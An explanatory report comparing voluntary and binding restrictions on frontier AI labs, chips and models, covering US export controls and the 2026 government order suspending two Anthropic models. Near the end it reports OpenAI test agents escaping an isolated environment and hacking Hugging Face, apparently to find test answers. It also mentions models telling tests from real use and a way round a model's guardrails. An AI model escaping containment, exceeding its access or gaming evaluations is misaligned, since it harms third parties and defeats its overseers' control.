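# Restricting frontier AI labs as well as their chips and models: self-regulation compared with binding rules

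## What is being restricted, and what "the same restrictions" could mean

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, licences and company promises that limit how companies build, sell and use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The few companies that work at this level are called frontier labs or frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments have put their firmest limits on the hardware these companies depend on. The United States, for example, forbids the export of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The labs work largely under their own rules. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated a safety policy for their most capable models in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry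 remained voluntary.

Given that contrast, some people ask why the companies should not face the same restrictions as the chips. The answer depends a good deal on what a rule can control and what "the same" means.

### Chips, models and companies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts the weights a little each time so that its predictions improve. The arithmetic this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. AI chips are processors that do this arithmetic in bulk. Performing 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in AI legislation, would take about 3,200 years on one chip that does 10^15 operations a second, or about two months on 20,000 such chips working together.

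Training a model on chips produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. People at the company developing the model decide what to train, how much compute to spend, which data to use and what to test for. They also decide whether staff may use the model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, and when and to whom to release it.

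Chips are the easiest of the three to control. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can supply one buyer and refuse another, which is much harder with an algorithm or a file. Officials can measure a chip's speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Very few firms design advanced chips, make them, or build the machines that make them, so a rule addressed to a handful of companies reaches most of the supply. Chips also matter a great deal to the performance of AI systems, and the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

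Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires, so chip rules become less effective at restricting existing abilities, even if they can still restrict new ones. Some powerful models also took relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed.

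A rule on models has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have usually used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists three advantages of this approach. Training compute closely tracks ability within one type of model, it is fairly easy to measure, and models above the threshold cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so smaller developers fall outside the rule without a special exemption.

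However, training compute soon became a less reliable proxy for a model's abilities. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to a different training method and to spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Lawmakers could instead write rules for models with specific dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to test for them.

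Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They support this approach by comparing how drugs and banks are regulated. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a pill does not usually become riskier after it ships. They supervise many banks as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a lab is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models, safeguards and internal uses after any one approval. The comparison is persuasive for the five to ten American firms they have in mind. It is less persuasive for a small firm that builds one dangerous specialised model and would never reach the spending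 threshold.

### Two readings of the question

Read literally, "the same restrictions" means that governments should apply the tools of chip control to labs. The main tools are licences, which give official permission before a sale; buyer checks, in which the seller finds out who the customer is and what the chips are for; and location checks for evidence that the chips are still where the seller sent them. Read more loosely, the phrase means only that labs should face rules with the same legal force as chip controls, even if the requirements differ.

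Some of these tools apply to AI more easily than others. The obvious counterpart of a licence is permission to train or release a model. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues for such a system, with independent tests before release and legal authority to halt a dangerous activity. It reasons that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Heim and colleagues, who are much warier of heavy controls, accept the same point for harms too large for anyone to compensate. Buyer checks also carry over, since a lab that sells access to a model can find out who its customers are.

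Location checks are poorly suited to labs, because everyone knows where the labs are and the worry is about what happens inside them. The more general mismatch is that export controls apply to transfers. Foreign staff aside, a company that trains a model and uses it on its own premises has transferred nothing, so a rule copied word for word from chip controls would not cover it.

A duty to publish a safety policy, with a fine for failing to do so, would satisfy the looser reading. But legal force can come in forms that even supporters of regulation dislike. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the US executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company with no specific statute or predetermined rules to bind it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants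 a federal law, contains a related complaint that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". So someone can want limits on labs as strong as those on chips without wanting officials to have the same discretion.

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry sets for itself, with no legal duty to keep them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, that no statute requires. A binding rule is a duty set in law that a public authority can enforce. These terms describe only legal force, so a company's own policy can be stricter than a law.

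### Six questions to ask of any rule

Restrictions often combine self-regulation with binding rules, so those labels are of limited use for comparing them. A better comparison covers who wrote each rule, whom it applies to, what it requires, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who can change it.

Food hygiene in the United Kingdom is a small test of these questions, because nearly the same scheme is compulsory in Wales and partly voluntary in England. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* explains that a food safety officer from the local council inspects each business and rates it from 0 to 5, based on how staff handle food, the condition of the premises and how the business manages safety. Officers visit the riskiest businesses every six months and lower-risk ones about every two years. The law requires owners to show the rating to customers in Wales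 but not in England.

| Question | Showing the rating in Wales | Showing the rating in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | The Welsh legislature, in a 2013 Act | The Food Standards Agency, as encouragement |
| Whom does it cover? | Outlets that serve or sell food, plus manufacturers and wholesalers | Outlets that serve or sell food |
| What does it demand? | A sticker in a prominent place, and an answer to any customer who asks | Nothing |
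| Who checks? | The local council | Nobody with power to compel |
| What does a breach cost? | A fixed penalty notice | Nothing |
| Who can change it? | The legislature | The agency; and any owner can take the sticker down |

Both columns cover only the sticker. Kitchen hygiene itself is required by law in England too, and an officer who finds an imminent risk to health must act, if necessary by closing the business. An English café therefore works under a binding rule on cleanliness and a voluntary one on disclosure, so the six questions have to be asked about each separately. AI law can split the other way, requiring labs to disclose but letting them decide how careful to be. Three US states have passed laws on labs' safety policies, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

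The hygiene scheme also gives some evidence of what legal force adds. In late 2025 the Food Standards Agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 food businesses. They found a sticker on show in 95% of outlets in Wales and 92% in Northern Ireland, where display is compulsory, and in 70% in England, where it is voluntary. The English rate had risen from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024 without a legal duty. But in a separate check on 413 English outlets with ratings of 0 to 2, the shoppers found only 71 stickers, and only one of those showed a valid rating. Most of the others seemed to come from an earlier inspection. Businesses also overstated their compliance, as 86% of those in England said by telephone that they displayed their rating. The agency ran no matching check on low-rated outlets in Wales, so the effect of a legal duty on the worst-rated businesses cannot be estimated from these figures.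 They do suggest that a voluntary scheme can have a fairly high display rate overall while failing on the businesses that customers most need to know about.

The comparison with kitchen hygiene has limits. Hygiene officers broadly agree on what a clean kitchen looks like, but no comparable agreement exists for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Deciding who checks is therefore much harder for AI, whether or not the rules are binding.

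Who can change a rule may matter as much, though it is easier to overlook. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act by itself, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires only an annual reassessment. A lab can rewrite its own safety policy at any time. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments within the past two years.

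### Where things stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, controls on chip exports remain in force, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten them. In June the US government briefly controlled access to two of Anthropic's models. The labs' own conduct falls mainly under a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The EU and a few US states have binding laws. The US has no federal statute on frontier safety, but Democrats take control of Congress in January and promise one. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent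 evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules as the leading proposals. It reports no consensus on which of them could pass, or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

Several lab leaders now ask for legislation, so the debate is not simply between companies and campaigners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that only a legal mandate can make every company comply (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reposted from Axios). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he nonetheless rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. President Trump prefers "self-policing" because he regards the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September accord as a step towards a standard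 for self-regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they govern, because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small developers cannot.

Critics of the industry distrust self-regulation for a reason that partly overlaps with Sacks's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race he proposes to slow. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives have shown they cannot be trusted without laws. Groups that favour compulsory audits, such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argue that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and outlaw superintelligence,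 AI that exceeds human abilities, arguing that people could not control it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports their objection that slowing down is not enough. A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier development halted so that Congress, which moves slowly, has time to write a good law.

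## How export controls work on chips, and what happened when they reached models

An export control forbids anyone to send listed goods or technology to certain places or people without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS has tightened the rules unevenly since then to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can use for frontier models.

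### From the performance test to the blacklist

BIS first has to decide which chips the rules cover. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. Under rules that date from October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the top tier at 4,800. Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips each score about 16,000. A lower-scoring chip can also fall into the top tier if it packs enough performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire together more small chips.

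Once a chip is listed, a seller needs a licence to send it to certain destinations, and a foreign owner needs one to pass it on. The tightest rules apply to Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that since October 2023 a seller has also needed permission to ship advanced chips to a third country if they are for a company headquartered in China or Macau. BIS can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions.

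Sellers do much of the checking. Whether a sale needs a licence often depends on what the seller knows about the buyer and the use, and export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the newest rule, BIS expects an exporter to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before going ahead (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

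BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of firms. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed firm anything that US export rules cover, and BIS can review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them. On 23 November 2026 it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

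The US blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating the company, which shows how slowly enforcement can move. According to the official chronology in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), US authorities opened the investigation in 2024, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that being on the Entity List does not prove a crime. Alibaba says the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, one of the seven firms, is a mistake.

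Nvidia's access to the investigators has also drawn criticism. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relies on a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce official in charge of export controls let Teter speak to enforcement staff about the Megaspeed case, and the staff told him that sharing details of an open investigation would be "highly unusual". A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure.

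Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks blacklisting Megaspeed is close to useless. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), from a German news aggregator, reports his objection that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to the company. That rule extends US control to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and without it Megaspeed might still buy chips made abroad. His objection probably goes too far, because since 19 November advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand have needed a licence even if the buyer is not blacklisted, unless an American company owns it.

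### The chip record since December 2025

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general argument for governing AI through chips, although US chip controls predate it. The paper claims that chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and that few firms make them. The past year has provided some evidence on these claims.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in the Business Times, puts the government's share of the revenue at 25%. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce then approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers,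 including firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to military suppliers. It also describes licensing records, released by a House committee chair in November, which show that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

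None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The 880,000 figure therefore measures how many chips officials were willing to permit and is a poor guide to how many China received. However, according to Reuters, a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought some H200s in October although it was on a US export blacklist.

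Buyers also proposed changes to the conditions. According to the committee's summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed terms in early 2026, Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, and Teter relayed their position to US officials on a call. Whether Commerce adopted any of the changes is unclear.

Counting chips and dealing with a few suppliers have worked fairly well. Officials knew how many chips were licensed for each buyer, and one company's decision stopped most of the trade. Withholding chips has worked less well. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in closed-door questioning on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

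#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies barred from buying a chip can still rent time on one in another country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its rules on China. Data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule did not expressly cover such sales, and BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice.

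BIS reversed its position with an interim rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and put it into force on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that share workloads count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit allows far less computing power than a frontier training run uses.

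The duty also applies after the sale, so the operator of a data centre abroad that already has the chips needs permission to start renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers that meet reporting conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain pre-approved entities are exempt.

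In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing limits by using data centres in third countries. Unusually, it also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that people inside the government disagreed over whether to issue it.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has broken the rules since 2023, a claim that *BIS Buys a New Toaster* openly mocks. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past deals "contestable". The rule is in force, and comments close on 19 January 2027.

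#### Location checks and the defence bill

A customs form gives a chip's location on the day of export, and location verification would let an official or a seller confirm its location later. Researchers have proposed timing a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. It also reports Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. The announcement undercuts the claim of infeasibility, though a seller's own software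 is weaker evidence than a check that the seller does not control.

Congress may make such checks compulsory through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed by mid-October. Lawmakers then pressed to add chip measures to the final text. Their cause gained support in November, when Huang resigned and then returned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, a suspicion Beijing calls baseless.

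Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the measures needed, gave it on 3 December. Three bills should therefore go into the package, though negotiators had not yet released its text:

- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and would aim to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced chips remotely. Eastland gives the length of the ban as at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing two days before Scott's approval, described it as permanent.
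- The Match Act would tell officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then extend US controls to foreign toolmakers. Late edits softened it, so that firms such as ASML of the Netherlands could still service restricted machines with US permission.

According to Eastland, the H200 falls just below the threshold for the Overwatch ban, and its sale would still require licences. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully against another measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

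### Whether the controls have slowed China

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three years of escalating restrictions failed to open a lasting gap with China, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen now work at or near the frontier for a fraction of the cost. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. Chinese models with openly published weights accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the controls sped up this change by pushing China towards cheap, open and self-sufficient technology. Beijing discouraged its labs from buying the H200, a better chip than they could get at home, to build demand for Chinese chips.

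The traffic figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenRouter's customers may well choose a model because it is cheap or because they can run it themselves, so a model's share of traffic is a poor measure of its capability. A more serious problem is that the controls had gaps throughout the period. If Chinese labs could rent American chips in Malaysia, their progress doesn't show whether a real shortage would have slowed them. Chinese firms do seem to have wanted the hardware, since some rented it abroad and others negotiated the H200 terms. Huang objects that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected home market. That argument is about the longer run and could be true even if the controls are slowing China today, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it. The record is consistent with controls that raised China's costs, but it gives no good estimate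 of how long they delayed its progress.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

A government that restricts chips has some reason to restrict the models trained on them too, because a foreign company with a copy of the weights could run the model without paying to train it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added the weights of certain AI models to the control list.

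Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The entry on weights remained in the regulations without effect until the interim rule of November 2026 formally removed it and most of the original rule's other provisions. When the government restricted two models in June 2026, it relied on different, more general powers.

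### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected users. Both can find flaws in software, which helps people who defend computer systems and people who attack them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

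On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. BIS calls this an "is-informed" letter. Officials can use one to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, without first publishing a general rule.

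The letter covered people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India. Anthropic's foreign staff therefore lost permission to use the company's models, except for permanent residents, whom the law does not count as foreign nationals. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that the same logic could apply to software connections, such as an internal tool that sends a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

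Although the order concerned foreigners, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening, including American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect of a ban of this kind when they say it locks most of the US labs' own engineers out of their flagship models. They reason that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. It may still have covered a large share of staff, but that share can't be worked out from the percentage who are foreign-born.

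### Partial reversal, full reversal and GPT-5.6 Sol

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic met officials about specific security issues. It chose not to sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to throw out the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, explains that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for four days some users had access to Mythos 5 but nobody had access to Fable 5, the version with more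 safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards.

Commerce lifted both controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said he was acting because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. A change to Anthropic's privacy policy remained after the controls ended. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company had amended the policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order.

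OpenAI's next model was released under a different arrangement. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, a developer that Mondaq does not name said it had shown its new models to the government in advance. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer's description fits GPT-5.6 Sol, and Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future models.

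Mondaq mentions no licence requirement in this case, so "restrictions" may be too strong a word. But the government that made the request had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, so the request would have been hard for the developer to refuse. The company kept its product on the market, and the government got a say over the first customers without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

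### The security reason and the objection to the process

The government never published its reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, though the laws it cited concern civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Mondaq's summary of public reporting, an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round Fable 5's guardrails, which might have given users access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, also thinks the concern may have been legitimate.

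Most of the detail about the alleged flaw comes from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that no tester had found a general method of defeating the safeguards, but conceded that somebody probably will eventually. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much circumvention of the safeguards is tolerable in a model with hundreds of millions of users.

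Even if officials were right about the flaw, the order was a poor remedy. Anyone who knows a way around the guardrails can use it, including American criminals, but the letter restricted access by nationality. The Harvard Law Review also points to a mismatch in the legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. It did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

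Lawyers disagree about how far the order stretched the law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority plausible and the facts murky. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. According to Mondaq, Commerce had apparently never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Mondaq also reports that Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Harvard Law Review says Anthropic might have escaped the controls through an exception for software already in wide circulation, but nobody tested that argument before the controls ended.

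In June 2026, BIS treated access to a model as an export, and in November it treated rented computing power in much the same way. Both times, earlier official advice had suggested otherwise, and Congress had not passed the bill that would have given BIS clear power over remote access.

The most widely supported objection was to the procedure. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to work with the government before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter, ten days later, imposed the compulsory clearance that the order had disclaimed, with no published criteria and even less process than the voluntary scheme. Transformer also called the result a licensing regime, though not one that anybody had asked for. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair process grounded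 in technical facts. It warned that applying the June standard to everyone would all but stop new releases across the industry.

The evidence strongly supports this objection's point about criteria, because developers had no test they could run beforehand to find out whether a model was allowed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not disclosed the order. R Street also suspects unequal treatment, because the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, and the staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

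The government's defence is that it needed to act quickly. A published rule takes months, and a dangerous flaw in a public product might cause harm sooner. The letter also explained how to apply for a licence, and the episode lasted 18 days. As a compromise, Mondaq suggests that BIS could use the holding category for new technologies on its control list to publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know what is controlled.

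### Both controls on the six questions

| Question | Chip controls | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | BIS, under a 2018 statute; the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule | The commerce secretary, in a letter that cited the same statute |
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone who exports listed chips, and anyone abroad who holds them | One company |
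| What does it demand? | A licence for certain destinations and uses, and checks on the buyer | A licence before any foreign national gets access |
| Who checks? | Sellers first, then BIS and the Justice Department | Commerce officials, in private talks with the company |
| What does a breach cost? | Civil or criminal penalties, and possibly a place on the Entity List | Civil or criminal penalties |
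| Who can change it? | BIS, by a rule that can take effect before public comment; Congress, by statute | The commerce secretary, by another letter |

The two columns match most closely on the penalties for a breach and differ most on what a company can know in advance. An exporter can look up a chip's score, the destination and the Entity List before signing a contract. Anthropic had nothing equivalent to check, and the standard for getting its models back emerged from negotiation.

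Chip limits are also easier to check, because an outside engineer can confirm a chip's performance, while deciding whether a model's guardrail is good enough takes judgement. In June the government and the company judged the same demonstration differently, and there was nobody independent to settle the disagreement.

Chip controls look less like settled law than their detail suggests. Officials allowed H200 sales in December 2025 and barred large-scale chip rental in November 2026, both without a new statute. The three chip bills would move part of that discretion to Congress. According to The Business Times, one of them would let lawmakers block licences for countries such as China, much as they can block arms sales. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by a former under secretary of commerce who ran the export-control system, describes the policy problems in the Anthropic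 case as intractable.

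## What those controls leave out: the developer's own conduct

Chip controls and the June order on Anthropic's models apply only to transfers, but much of a frontier lab's work involves no transfer. Suppose an American company buys 100,000 advanced chips from an American seller, installs them in Texas and trains a model on them. It needs no export licence, and the chip rules require nothing more of it unless it sells the chips, rents them out or moves them abroad.

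Under those rules, the company can then run its project as it likes. It does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities, and it can let staff use an untested version. It decides how carefully to isolate a model that can break into computers. It breaks no chip rule by guarding the weights badly, although anyone who steals them commits a crime. It does not have to report anything that goes wrong, and it can move on to a stronger model as fast as it wants.

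Chip controls are meant to keep hardware away from foreign adversaries, so none of this makes them a failure. But strict chip controls are not evidence that anyone supervises the labs. Several incidents in 2026 began while companies were testing models or using them internally, so they help show whether labs need supervision.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which could carry out long sequences of actions on a computer without a person approving each step. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators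 believe the agents were looking for material that would reveal the test answers. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to such tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

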